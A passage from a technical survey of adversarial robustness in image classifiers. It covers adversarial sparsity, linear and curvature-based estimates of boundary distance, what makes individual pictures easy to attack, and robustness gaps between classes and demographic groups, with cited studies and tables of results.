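These results are about random noise, but a picture that withstands random noise can still have an adversarial example very close by. Sampling also misses rare errors. If the chance of an error is one in a million, 10,000 noisy copies will usually contain none. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) estimates such small probabilities in stages. For example, a tenth of the copies might have a margin below some level, and a tenth of those might have a margin below a lower level. Six stages like this reach a probability of one in a million.

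### Adversarial sparsity

Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, keep the attacker but restrict where the attack may search. The larger the region an attacker needs, the fewer adversarial examples there are likely to be. For an ℓ2 budget of ε, they measure this as follows:

1. Choose a random direction.
2. Allow only changes of length ε that lie within an angle α of that direction.
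3. Use a modified PGD attack to find the smallest α at which the attack succeeds.
4. Repeat for 100 random directions and average the angles.

The result, called adversarial sparsity, is higher for a more robust picture. For a flat boundary, a short calculation links it to the boundary distance. Nearly every random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary, and tilting a change of length ε by an angle α moves it ε × sin α towards the boundary. The attack therefore succeeds when:

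sin α = boundary distance ÷ ε

At a budget of 4, the two cat pictures would have sparsities of about 0.23 and 1.12 radians, or 13 and 64 degrees.

For ℓ∞ attacks, Olivier and Raj start with a random change that moves every pixel value up or down by the full ε. They then let the attacker reset some randomly chosen values and count how many it must reset to cause an error. The table gives averages over the pictures for which the attack could succeed. Each row for adversarially trained networks combines two networks, one trained for each norm.

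| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy under ℓ2 attack at 0.5 | ℓ2 sparsity (radians) | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 | ℓ∞ sparsity (values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, standard training | 0% | 0.180 | 0% | 57 |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 67.3% | 0.553 | 47.2% | 277 |
| WideResNet-70-16, newer adversarial training | 80.4% | 0.545 | 65.8% | 202 |

An attacker on the standard network needs to control only 57 of the 3,072 values. If successful changes were scattered at random among all the possible up-and-down patterns, this would mean about one pattern in 10¹⁷ causes an error. For the adversarially trained ResNet18, it would be about one in 10⁸³. These figures are only rough illustrations, because successful changes tend to resemble each other.

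The WideResNet is more accurate under attack than the ResNet18 but has a lower average sparsity, probably because the average leaves out every picture that withstands the attack. If better training first protects the pictures that were already hard to attack, the ones left in the average are easier to attack.

Sparsity differs greatly between pictures. Over 100 pictures, the standard network's sparsity had a standard deviation of 0.144 for ℓ2 attacks and 52.8 for ℓ∞ attacks, nearly as large as the averages. The choice of random directions can't explain this spread, because the ℓ2 angles for a single picture varied between directions with a standard deviation below 0.022, so an average over 100 directions has a margin of error of at most about 0.004. Olivier and Raj found an even wider spread after adversarial training, but the average for ℓ2 attacks also roughly tripled, so the spread may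 not have grown relative to the average.

They also used a picture's sparsity on the standard network to predict whether an adversarially trained network would get it right. At the threshold where the two kinds of error were equally common, the precision was 67%, meaning that the trained network got right 67% of the pictures it was predicted to get right. It is hard to tell whether this is useful. If "right" means right under attack, predicting that the network would get every picture right would have had a precision of 67% for the ℓ2-trained ResNet18 in the table and 47% for the ℓ∞-trained one.

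Sparsity can also be a misleading measure of how many changes cause errors. Olivier and Raj give the example of a picture that the classifier gets wrong whenever one particular pixel becomes brighter. Half of all allowed changes would then cause an error, yet the average sparsity would be high. The sparsity is zero when the random starting change brightens the pixel, but when it darkens the pixel, the attacker may have to reset many values before that pixel is one of them.

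### Choosing a measure

When an attacker's budget is known, robust accuracy at that budget is the natural measure; otherwise, the full robustness curve is more informative. Boundary distance is the right measure for a single picture under attack. Average-case robustness is better suited to accidental noise, such as noise from a poor camera sensor. Han and colleagues recommend average-case robustness for understanding and debugging a model, and adversarial robustness for security.

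Sparsity is most useful for comparing models that all score 0% under attack. Compressing each picture as a JPEG before classifying it left the standard ResNet18 at 0% accuracy under attack, but raised its ℓ∞ sparsity from 57 to 81 and lowered its ℓ2 sparsity from 0.180 to 0.161. JPEG compression therefore seems to remove some ℓ∞ attacks. Olivier and Raj want accuracy under attack to remain the main benchmark.

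*ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proposes a compromise that counts a region as robust if only a small share of it is adversarial. Deciding this exactly is PP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as 3-SAT, so the paper uses a probabilistic method with an error limit that the user can set.

### Differences that come from the measurement

Two pictures can appear to differ in robustness only because an attack worked better on one of them. Suppose a verifier and an attack together place one picture's distance to the decision boundary between 0.010 and 0.014, and another's between 0.012 and 0.030. The second picture would look about twice as robust from the attack alone, but the ranges overlap, so either picture could be closer to the boundary. Verification narrows such ranges only when it finishes. Bosman and colleagues ran into time and memory limits, and found that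 complete verification required too much computation to give dependable robustness distributions for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

The random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training, can also change the result. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. All ten reached about 99.5% accuracy. Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 digits for each network. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, it certified 54.3% of the digits on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks.

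This difference in robustness is smaller than it looks. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a shift of only about 0.001 in the boundary distances could change the share by 30 percentage points. Some of the variation may also come from the verifier, because Le and Cao counted only the proofs it completed within its limit of five minutes per digit.

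Le and Cao also checked whether seeds that made a network more robust on some pictures did so on others. They split the 100 digits into halves, and the networks' scores on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.97, so some seeds seem to have made networks more robust on digits in general. For networks that classified pictures of the surface of Mars by whether they showed frost, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. The seed may also have affected which of these pictures were robust, though ten networks are too few to measure a correlation precisely. Averaging each picture's distance over several networks would reduce the effect of any one seed.

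The choice of norm can even reverse the order of two pictures. Suppose a network's scores are nearly linear around each picture, and both pictures have a margin of 1. For one picture, each of the 3,072 pixel values affects the margin with a weight of 0.01. For the other, only 100 values matter, each with a weight of 0.1. The formulas for a linear classifier then give these boundary distances:

| Values that affect the margin | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance |
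|---|---|---|
| All 3,072, with weight 0.01 | 0.033 | 1.80 |
| Only 100, with weight 0.1 | 0.100 | 1.00 |

The first picture would be easier to attack under the ℓ∞ norm and the second under the ℓ2 norm, so which one is more robust depends on the norm.

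## What makes one data point easier to attack than another?

Deep networks have no formula for boundary distance, but the one for linear classifiers gives a useful estimate. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, treat the network as linear around the picture and calculate, for each rival label:

estimated boundary distance = margin over that label ÷ size of the margin's gradient

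An image's margin against a rival class is the classifier's score for the predicted class minus its score for the rival. The gradient measures how steeply this margin changes as the pixel values change. Dividing the margin by the gradient's size estimates how large a perturbation must be to make the rival win. The gradient's size is its Euclidean length for ℓ2 attacks and the sum of its absolute values for ℓ∞ attacks. The smallest result across all rivals is the estimate for the image.

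A picture can therefore be fragile because its margin is small, because the margin falls steeply, or both. With a margin of 0.2 and a gradient length of 0.5, the estimated ℓ2 distance is 0.4. A margin of 4 and a gradient length of 10 give the same distance, although the network's confidence seems much higher for the second picture.

The nearest label can be one that scores lower than the runner-up. Suppose "cat" scores 3.1, "dog" 2.4 and "frog" 1.1, so the margins are 0.7 over "dog" and 2.0 over "frog". If the gradients of these margins have lengths 0.5 and 2.5, dividing each margin by its gradient length gives distances of 1.4 to "dog" and 0.8 to "frog", so the easiest attack changes the label to "frog".

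### When curvature spoils the estimate

The slope may change between the picture and the boundary. If the scores start out nearly flat and then steepen, dividing the margin by the slope at the picture overestimates the distance. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) proves a lower limit on the distance by dividing by the steepest slope anywhere in the region between the picture and the boundary. *Neural Expansion* (2026) gives the size of the simple estimate's error in a chosen direction as the part of the margin that the linear approximation leaves out, divided by the slope.

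Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, add a term for curvature. After a move of length r in the steepest direction:

margin ≈ starting margin − slope × r + ½ × curvature × r²

The estimated distance is the smallest r that makes this zero. With a starting margin of 0.5 and a slope of 1, it depends on the curvature as follows:

- With no curvature, the distance is 0.50, the same as the simple estimate.
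- With a curvature of −2, the margin falls faster and faster, and the distance is 0.37.
- With a curvature of 0.75, the fall slows down, and the distance is 0.67.
- With a curvature of 1.5, the margin never reaches zero in this direction, and the formula gives no distance.

Xu and colleagues tested their estimate on YOLOv8s, an object detector, with attacks that made a pedestrian disappear from its output. They calculated the estimate from the unaltered picture, then counted the steps each attack needed. On two datasets, the rank correlation between the estimate and the step count was 0.98 and 0.92 for PGD (1 means identical order), and 0.61 and 0.70 for an attack designed for object detectors. If each PGD step has a fixed length, as is usual for ℓ2 attacks, the number of steps is itself almost a measure of distance, which makes the high PGD correlations less surprising.

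Curvature matters less when the boundary is close. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) tested the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary on small ReLU networks and found it typically accurate, especially in the larger ones. But the test points lay between the boundaries of two related classifiers, so the distances were probably short. For longer distances, the DeepFool attack recalculates the linear estimate after each move, which *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021) describes as potentially more accurate but requiring more computation.

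Like PGD, the estimate can also fail when a defence makes the gradient zero, as thermometer encoding often does. The estimated distance is then infinite even when the boundary is close. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the estimate, because it multiplies the margin and the gradient by the same factor.

### How far the margin alone can take you

If the slope were the same at every picture, ranking pictures by margin would also rank them by distance to the decision boundary. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested how closely the two rankings agree in adversarially trained networks. For 19 CIFAR-10 and 13 CIFAR-100 networks, they used an attack to estimate every test picture's ℓ∞ distance to the boundary, then compared the ranking by distance with the ranking by margin.

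In 30 of the 32 networks, the Kendall correlation between a picture's margin and its distance from the boundary was between 0.68 and 0.85. If there are no ties, this means that in 84% to 92% of pairs of pictures, the one with the larger margin was also farther from the boundary. Differences in the margin therefore seem to explain more of the variation in distance in these networks than differences in the slope. The strength of the correlation didn't depend on the network's robust accuracy.

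The other two networks had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.43. Their training methods directly push the boundary away from the pictures, which may have weakened the usual link between the scores and the distance to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62 by training a small additional network to predict that distance using each picture's internal representation.

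Computing a margin takes only one run of the network, so a deployed classifier could use small margins to flag pictures that may be easy to attack. But a cutoff high enough to catch 95% of the pictures vulnerable at 8/255 also flagged 12% to 33% of the robust ones in the 30 networks, and about 83% in the other two. A flag also doesn't show whether the label is correct, and an attacker who knows about the check could avoid it by moving a picture well past the boundary, where the margin is large again.

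### Pictures that lie close to another class

The estimate describes how a picture is fragile, but not why its margin is small or its slope is steep. One possible reason is that the picture really resembles another class.

In Shi and Ding's two-class model, described earlier, some points are fragile even under the best possible classifier. If each class's centre lies four standard deviations from the boundary, about one point in 44 lies at least two standard deviations closer to the other class than its own centre does, and so is at most half as far from the boundary as a typical point. Moving the boundary away from these points would bring it closer to points of the other class.

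Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness. They report that robust accuracy tends to be higher when the examples of a class lie close together and the classes lie far apart, and that adversarial examples are common in regions with little data. Both patterns fit this explanation, but comparisons of whole datasets are only indirect evidence about why a particular picture is easy to attack. Bartoldson and colleagues' study gives a more direct hint, because some of the pictures their best network got wrong under attack were hard for people to recognise before the attack.

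### Pictures near an example the network has memorised

A picture may also be easier to attack because of its neighbours in the training data. Suppose someone has mislabelled a training picture of a dog as "cat", and a correctly labelled dog lies at an ℓ2 distance of 2 from it. A network that fits both labels must put a boundary between them, so at least one of the two pictures is within 1 of the boundary. If the network also scores each picture's label 3 higher than the other class, the difference between the cat and dog scores has to change by 6 over a distance of 2. New pictures of dogs in the same area will be close to a boundary too. A correctly labelled but unusual picture, such as a dog that looks like a cat, can have the same effect.

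Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares is the clearest evidence for this cause, since his network became fragile only when it trained long enough to fit the wrong labels. Elsayed and colleagues' results on handwritten digits are also consistent with it. They gave 80% of the training digits a wrong label, then trained one network with an ordinary loss and another with a loss that rewards large estimated boundary distances at the input and inner layers. The network trained with the distance-based loss classified 96.4% of test digits correctly, compared with 93.9% for the ordinary one, perhaps because it is hard for a network to memorise isolated wrong labels while keeping its boundary far from every example. However, this experiment measured accuracy on unaltered digits, not robustness.

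A direct test for photographs would be to remove one suspicious training picture, retrain the network several times and measure whether the picture's neighbours move away from the decision boundary, but neither experiment did this.

### Reliance on fine detail

Any picture can be split into coarse patterns, such as a large dark shape, and fine ones, such as the hairs in a cat's fur. The fine patterns are called high-frequency because their brightness changes quickly from one pixel to the next. Many attacks mainly alter these fine patterns, so a picture that the network can recognise only by its fine detail should be easier to attack.

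Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, measured how much a network relies on a picture's fine detail. They removed the finest detail, then the next finest, until the network changed its answer. The point where the answer changes is the picture's "flipping frequency", on a scale of up to 32 bands. A high value means that the network needs fine detail to keep its answer. The table compares two CIFAR-10 classes in an adversarially trained ResNet18.

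| Class | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Average flipping frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least vulnerable | 92.5% | 64.8% | 1.06 |
| Most vulnerable | 48.3% | 16.4% | 9.44 |

The difference is large, but it doesn't show that fine detail causes the fragility. The network also misclassified more than half of the clean pictures in the vulnerable class. If its confidence was low for most of that class, the margins would be small, and either an attack or a loss of detail could easily change its prediction.

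Nayak and colleagues also argue that boundary distance isn't enough to describe a picture's vulnerability, because pictures at similar distances needed different numbers of attack steps. This is weak evidence, because the number of steps depends on the attack's settings and the path it takes. The distances were also measured by how much successful attacks changed each picture, and smaller changes might have worked. An attacker who can change a picture only by a fixed amount is limited by the picture's distance from the boundary, however many steps the attack takes.

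In one test, a score combining distance and flipping frequency was used to flag unreliable predictions. For the adversarially trained network, 35.2% of the pictures flagged by this score were misclassified, compared with 23.5% of those flagged by distance alone. This suggests that the two measures contain different information, but the test was about ordinary mistakes, not attacks.

### Small objects with weak texture

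Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, predict attackability from the picture without using the model under attack. They noticed that attacks succeed more often on pictures where the object is small or has weak texture, and combined the two in a measure called Object Texture Intensity:

OTI = sum of texture strength over the object's pixels ÷ number of values in the picture

A standard filter measures texture strength as the size of the brightness change between neighbouring pixels, and a separate network marks which pixels belong to the main object. If the object fills 25% of a greyscale picture and has an average texture strength of 0.2, the OTI is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. If it fills 5% and has a strength of 0.1, the OTI is 0.005, and the picture should be easier to attack.

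Liang and colleagues ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by OTI and selected the lowest 10%. They used models they had access to, such as a ResNet50 or a vision transformer, to make adversarial examples from these images, then tested the examples on other models. The table shows the average increase in the attack's success rate compared with randomly selected images.

| Attack and target models | ℓ∞ budget | Increase in percentage points |
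|---|---|---|
| Six attacks made on one model, eight undefended targets | 10/255 | 13.4 |
| Four attacks made on several models at once | 10/255 | 13.6 |
| Attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label | 16/255 | 6.8 |
| Attacks on six adversarially trained targets | – | 12.2 |

The object's area alone generally predicted attack success better than the texture of the whole picture, and OTI predicted it better than either. The pattern also held for 200 medical pictures where a network had to outline a growth in the gut. All the results come from a single run, but with about 5,000 selected pictures, the sampling error is below one percentage point.

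It's less clear what the increase measures, because Liang and colleagues' formula counts an attack as successful whenever the model mislabels the attacked picture, even if it also mislabels the clean one. Small, faint objects are probably harder to recognise anyway. If an adversarially trained model misclassified 25% of all clean pictures and 37% of the selected ones, the increase would be 12 points even if the attack did nothing. Leaving out pictures that the model gets wrong without an attack would show how much of the increase is due to the attack.

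OTI measures how much texture the object has, while flipping frequency measures how much detail the network needs. OTI therefore need not contradict the findings on fine detail, even though strong texture consists largely of high frequencies. For example, a network may still recognise a large, strongly textured zebra in a blurred picture, but it may need all of the little texture that a small, faint bird has.

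### Correlation and cause

Pictures with small objects may differ from other pictures in many ways, such as being more cluttered or belonging to classes that are harder to tell apart. To find out whether object size itself matters, you would have to shrink the object in a picture, keep everything else the same and measure how the boundary distance changes. Liang and colleagues argue that shrinking the object or blurring the picture moves it towards the boundary, but their experiments compare different pictures instead of edited versions of the same one. Nayak and colleagues do edit pictures, but they measure whether removing detail changes the label, not whether it makes the picture easier to attack.

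For contrast, a short argument can replace the experiment. Suppose a classifier gives a picture the same label at any contrast, as people usually do, and that an attack of size 2 turns a cat into a dog. If you halve the contrast of the attacked picture, the label is still "dog". But this picture is the same as the half-contrast cat with an attack of size 1. The argument also works in reverse, so for this classifier:

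boundary distance at half contrast = half the original boundary distance

Real networks are somewhat sensitive to contrast, so the relationship is only approximate for them. But it is still a reason to expect that lowering a picture's contrast makes it more fragile under a fixed budget, because the same attack becomes larger relative to what the picture shows. This may explain part of OTI's success, since halving the contrast also halves the texture strength, but it doesn't explain the effect of object size.

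### Does fragility belong to the picture or to the model?

*Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) used four ordinary networks of different designs to test whether fragility depends only on the image, in which case a measurement on one model would apply to any other. The paper called an image attackable if FGSM could change its label with an ℓ∞ change below 0.05 (about 13/255), and robust if changing the label required more than 0.39.

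Raina and Gales trained a small detector on the internal representations of each of three networks, then averaged the detectors' predictions for new pictures on the fourth network, a WideResNet. For comparison, they also made predictions from the average confidence of the same three networks. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pictures that were flagged correctly with the share of relevant pictures that were flagged. A perfect detector scores 1.

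| Pictures to find | CIFAR-10: confidence | CIFAR-10: detector | CIFAR-100: confidence | CIFAR-100: detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable on all four networks | 0.643 | 0.682 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Attackable only on the WideResNet | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Robust on all four networks | 0.090 | 0.251 | 0.074 | 0.565 |

The detector was only slightly better than confidence at finding attackable pictures. It scored 0.831, but if 65% of the pictures were attackable, flagging every picture would score 0.79. It was much better than confidence at finding robust pictures. But when Raina and Gales measured the distances with PGD, and lowered the threshold for a robust picture from 0.39 to 0.10, its scores for those pictures fell to 0.048 on CIFAR-10 and 0.233 on CIFAR-100.

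The second row shows that nearly every picture that was attackable on the WideResNet was also attackable on at least one of the other networks. Raina and Gales chose the cutoff that gave the best score, and flagging every picture was one of the options. A best score of 0.006 therefore means that at most about 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 pictures were attackable only on the WideResNet. For CIFAR-100, the limit is about 0.9%.

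This is partly because 0.05 is a large budget for ordinary networks, which often fail at much smaller ones. Differences between models are easier to see in the distances themselves. In Bosman and colleagues' tests, these distances were correlated between networks but could differ considerably for the same picture. An attack can also exploit a weakness specific to one network, as with the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues identified. How much the picture and the model each matter therefore depends on the budget and on how similar the models are.

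The choice of attack seems to matter less. On each of the three networks used for training, Raina and Gales compared the ranking of pictures under FGSM with their ranking under five other attacks, including PGD, and the rank correlations were mostly between 0.82 and 0.95. An attack that needs little compute can therefore rank pictures fairly well, even if it overstates the distances.

Newer measures also depend on models. According to Liang and colleagues, Levy and colleagues (2024) use several substitute models to estimate how well an adversarial example will transfer, while Karunanayake and colleagues (2025) use the share of near-zero values in one substitute's loss gradient. The second measure mixes the two parts of the first-order estimate, because the loss gradient is small both when the margin is large and when the scores change little with the input. It also changes if you multiply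 all the scores by a constant, even though this makes no picture easier or harder to attack. Using several models reduces the influence of any one model, but they may all share weaknesses that the target doesn't have.

### When a small change alters the true class

Some pictures are close to a boundary because a small change would alter their true class. For example, the true class of a grid of cells might depend only on whether the centre cell is above or below zero. If the centre cell is 0.5, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.2 can lower it to −0.7, which changes the true class. A correct classifier would then change its answer, but the robustness test counts that change as a failure, so a classifier can pass only by giving the wrong answer. If the centre cell starts at 5, this conflict doesn't arise, because the same attacker can't push it below zero.

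The altered grid is an invariance-based adversarial example if the classifier keeps its original answer. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, because the true class changes and the model's answer stays the same. It therefore makes sense to require a constant answer only for budgets up to the distance from a picture to the nearest input that truly belongs to another class.

An attacker can erase the object in some low-contrast photographs with a commonly used perturbation budget. Suppose an evenly grey object is 12/255 brighter than its evenly grey background. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel, an attacker can darken the object by 6/255 and brighten the background by 6/255, which makes the object disappear. No classifier can then recognise it, and one that still gives the original label is guessing. A high-contrast object of the same size would remain clearly visible after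 the same attack.

The 727 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid show that this problem also occurs outside invented examples. The usual score counts these pictures as failures of the network. Some of the attacked pictures counted as successes could be invariance-based examples, but nobody asked people to label those. Looking for them properly would require an attack that tries to change people's answers without changing the network's.

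Adversarial training with one fixed budget gives each attacked picture its original label, even if the picture no longer shows that class. This teaches the network to ignore meaningless changes to clear pictures, but when a picture is close to another class, it can teach the network to ignore the difference between the two classes.

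## Do some classes and groups get less robustness than others?

Pictures that resemble another class tend to be easy to attack, and some classes contain many more such pictures than others. In CIFAR-10, cats can be hard to tell from dogs, while few other things look like a car. One adversarially trained network classified 66% of cars correctly under attack, but only 17% of cats. Networks that classify faces can have similar gaps between groups of people.

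### Robustness bias

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, use the term robustness bias when the pictures in one group are significantly closer to the decision boundary, or farther from it, than the rest. For a budget ε, they measure it among the pictures that the classifier gets right:

robustness bias at ε = | share of the group with boundary distance above ε − same share for everyone else |

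A classifier can be equally accurate on two groups and still be less robust for one of them. In one illustration, two classifiers label every point correctly. An attacker can change the first classifier's predicted label for 70% of one group and 30% of the other, and the second classifier's for 30% of each group.

Because the result depends on ε, they also compare the areas under the groups' robustness curves, which amounts to comparing average distances to the decision boundary. If a group's average is 0.15 and everyone else's is 0.20, the group's score is −0.25. Misclassified pictures count as having distance zero, so a group can look less robust just because the classifier is less accurate on it.

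Nanda and colleagues trained five common networks in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two sets of face photographs, Adience and UTKFace. On UTKFace, where the networks had to predict a person's age group, pictures of Black people and of people aged 40 to 60 tended to be less robust in all the networks, while pictures of Asian people and of children up to 15 tended to be more robust. For people aged 15 to 25 or over 60, the result depended on the network.

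Two attacks agreed on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 708 of 755 comparisons. This is good evidence for the direction of the gaps, but it doesn't show that they are large. Some of the gaps may come from earlier training, since networks pretrained on ImageNet showed them after a single pass through the face data. Nanda and colleagues stress that predicting age from a face is a flawed task, and that they used it only to show that such bias can occur.

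### Cats, dogs and cars

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of pictures in every class. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet18, calculated from the paper's error rates, with PGD attacks at 8/255.

| Class | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Under PGD, ordinary training | Under PGD, adversarial training |
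|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 0% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 0% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 0% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 0% | 65.7% |

Cats do worse under attack partly because the adversarially trained network misclassifies more of them to begin with. But even among the pictures it classified correctly without an attack, PGD changed the label of 73% of the cats and 30% of the cars.

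Xu and colleagues report a gap of 9.5 percentage points in clean accuracy between cats and cars before adversarial training, although they describe the gaps at that stage as negligible. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the worst class was about 9 points below the average after ordinary training and about 30 points below it after adversarial training.

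Adversarial training therefore widened an existing gap in clean accuracy in percentage points, but the ratio between the error rates hardly changed. The ordinary network misclassified cats 6.3 times as often as cars, and the adversarially trained one 5.7 times as often.

Ordinary networks show no gap between classes under attack at 8/255 because that budget is large enough to reduce every class to 0% accuracy, however far its pictures are from the boundary. Nanda and colleagues measured the distances to the boundary and found differences between classes in ordinary networks too.

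### Why the harder class can lose out

Xu and colleagues asked whether the wider gaps were just a side effect of lower average accuracy. To find out, they analysed a linear classifier on two equally common, normally distributed classes, one more spread out than the other. They proved that the boundary that minimises errors under attack is closer to the spread-out class than the boundary that minimises clean errors is.

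An example in one dimension shows why. Suppose the compact class is centred at −3 with a standard deviation of 1, the spread-out class is centred at +3 with a standard deviation of 2, and an attacker can move any point by 1. The best boundary for clean points is at −0.78, and the best one under attack is at −0.34. They give these error rates:

| Boundary | Compact class, clean | Spread-out class, clean | Compact class, attacked | Spread-out class, attacked |
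|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.78 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.3% |
| −0.34 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 12.1% |

A move of 1 is a whole standard deviation for the compact class but only half of one for the spread-out class, so with the original boundary, the attack adds more errors in the compact class. Moving the boundary away from that class prevents many of these errors and adds fewer new ones in the spread-out class. The average error under attack falls from 9.7% to 8.5%, but the spread-out class, which was already harder to classify, now has more errors with or without an attack.

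The model explains how training for the best average can sacrifice a hard class, but real networks differ from it. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training raised the error on clean images even for cars and ships, and it improved accuracy under attack for all four classes in the table. The model also doesn't explain what makes a class hard.

Benz and colleagues attribute the low robustness of some classes mainly to their similarity to other classes. Their networks often confused cats with dogs. On CIFAR-100, they confused different kinds of people with each other far more often than with reptiles. The same classes on CIFAR-10 also tended to be strong or weak across several network designs and training settings, which suggests that the pattern comes mostly from the data.

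### Are more robust networks more equal?

These early results come from networks that are much less robust than today's best, but the gaps haven't disappeared. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, a 2025 paper on class-wise adversarial training, identified cat and deer as the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 classes in experiments with ResNet18s.

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 17 CIFAR-10 networks that RobustBench had tested against ℓ2 attacks. Each class's score depends on how much more confident the network is in the correct class than in any other. Cat had the lowest score in 13 networks and dog in the other four. The table shows four of the networks. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when all classes have the same score.

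| Robust accuracy | Lowest class score | Highest class score | Gap | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82.3% | 0.283 (cat) | 0.616 (car) | 0.333 | 0.135 |
| 73.7% | 0.047 (dog) | 0.158 (horse, truck) | 0.111 | 0.194 |
| 69.2% | 0.024 (dog) | 0.258 (truck) | 0.234 | 0.327 |
| 66.1% | 0.039 (cat) | 0.166 (horse) | 0.127 | 0.218 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust networks tend to treat classes less equally, because the gap between the highest and lowest class scores tends to be larger. But inequality relative to the average, measured by the Gini coefficient, shows the opposite trend. Across five ImageNet networks, the gap grew from 1.13 to 1.23 as robust accuracy rose from 25% to 38%, while the Gini coefficient fell from 0.45 to 0.30. A small gap can also mean that every class is weak. In the network with the smallest gap in the table, the weakest class scores a sixth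 of what cats score in the most robust network.

The scores that Shah and colleagues call certified are better read as a measure of confidence. The method rescales the network's outputs by an adjustable constant before calculating the scores. Changing this constant from 1 to 2.7 lowers the most robust network's average score from 0.465 to 0.330 without moving any decision boundary.

The 17 networks also date from about 2019 to 2021. In them, the same classes are weak under many training methods, but these results don't show how large the gaps are in newer networks, such as those of Bartoldson and colleagues or Wu and colleagues.

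### Do certificates favour some classes?

Randomized smoothing can favour some classes because its vote can eliminate a class whose region is narrow. Suppose inputs lie on a line, and a classifier assigns label B between −0.5 and 0.5 and label A everywhere else. At the centre of B's region, noise with σ = 0.5 leaves 68% of the noisy copies of the input inside the region, so B wins the vote. With σ = 1, only 38% stay inside. A then wins the vote everywhere, so the smoothed classifier never returns B.

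*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that class accuracies became more unequal as the noise increased. At σ = 0.5, more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes had an accuracy of zero. Smoothing doesn't always cause such a collapse. Carlini and colleagues combined a denoiser with an ordinary classifier and classified 72.3% of pictures correctly at the same noise level, which would be impossible if eight of the ten classes had zero accuracy. But Xu and colleagues also found unequal class accuracies with smoothing, so milder inequality seems to be a more general problem.

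*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) proposes a remedy that penalizes the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix during training. The confusion matrix records how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other class, and its largest eigenvalue measures its overall size. The paper also proves a limit on the worst class's error. All of this evidence concerns smoothing, so it doesn't show whether certified training or Lipschitz networks have similar gaps.

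### Raising the weakest class

One remedy is to give weak classes more weight in the loss. After each pass through the training data, Benz and colleagues raised the weight of every class with below-average accuracy by 0.05 and lowered the weights of the others by the same amount. With adversarial training, this raised robust accuracy for cats by about 7 percentage points but lowered the average across all classes from 48.8% to 40.2%. The other nine classes must have lost an average of about 10 points.

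Xu and colleagues instead treated clean errors separately from boundary errors, which are mistakes on pictures that the network gets right until someone attacks them. Their program repeatedly checked each class on held-out pictures. If a class had too many clean errors, it gave those errors more weight. For boundary errors, it could raise the weight, train the class with a larger perturbation budget (up to 16/255), or both. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

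| Training method | Average clean accuracy | Worst class, clean | Average under PGD | Worst class under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| TRADES | 80.4% | 60.9% | 50.7% | 22.4% |
| Class weights | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| Class budgets | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| Weights and budgets | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

Using both remedies lowered average clean accuracy by 1.5 points compared with ordinary adversarial training, but raised both average and worst-class accuracy under attack. Compared with TRADES, using both raised worst-class accuracy under attack by 8.1 points and lowered the average under attack by 3.4. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, using both improved average and worst-class accuracy over ordinary adversarial training, both on clean images and under attack. Xu and colleagues tested only with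 PGD, and a stronger attack could lower the accuracies under attack.

When Xu and colleagues gave more weight to boundary errors on the deer class, those errors fell only slightly and clean errors rose. Training with a larger perturbation budget reduced the boundary errors without increasing clean errors.

Later methods also adjust training for each class. According to Shah and colleagues, CFA (2023) adapts the strength of the training attack to the class. The method in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* greatly improved robustness on cat and deer, slightly reduced it on some strong classes, and had the lowest variance between classes of all the methods compared, including under AutoAttack. Low variance alone would be a poor goal, since weakening the strong classes also reduces it.

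### When class scores mislead

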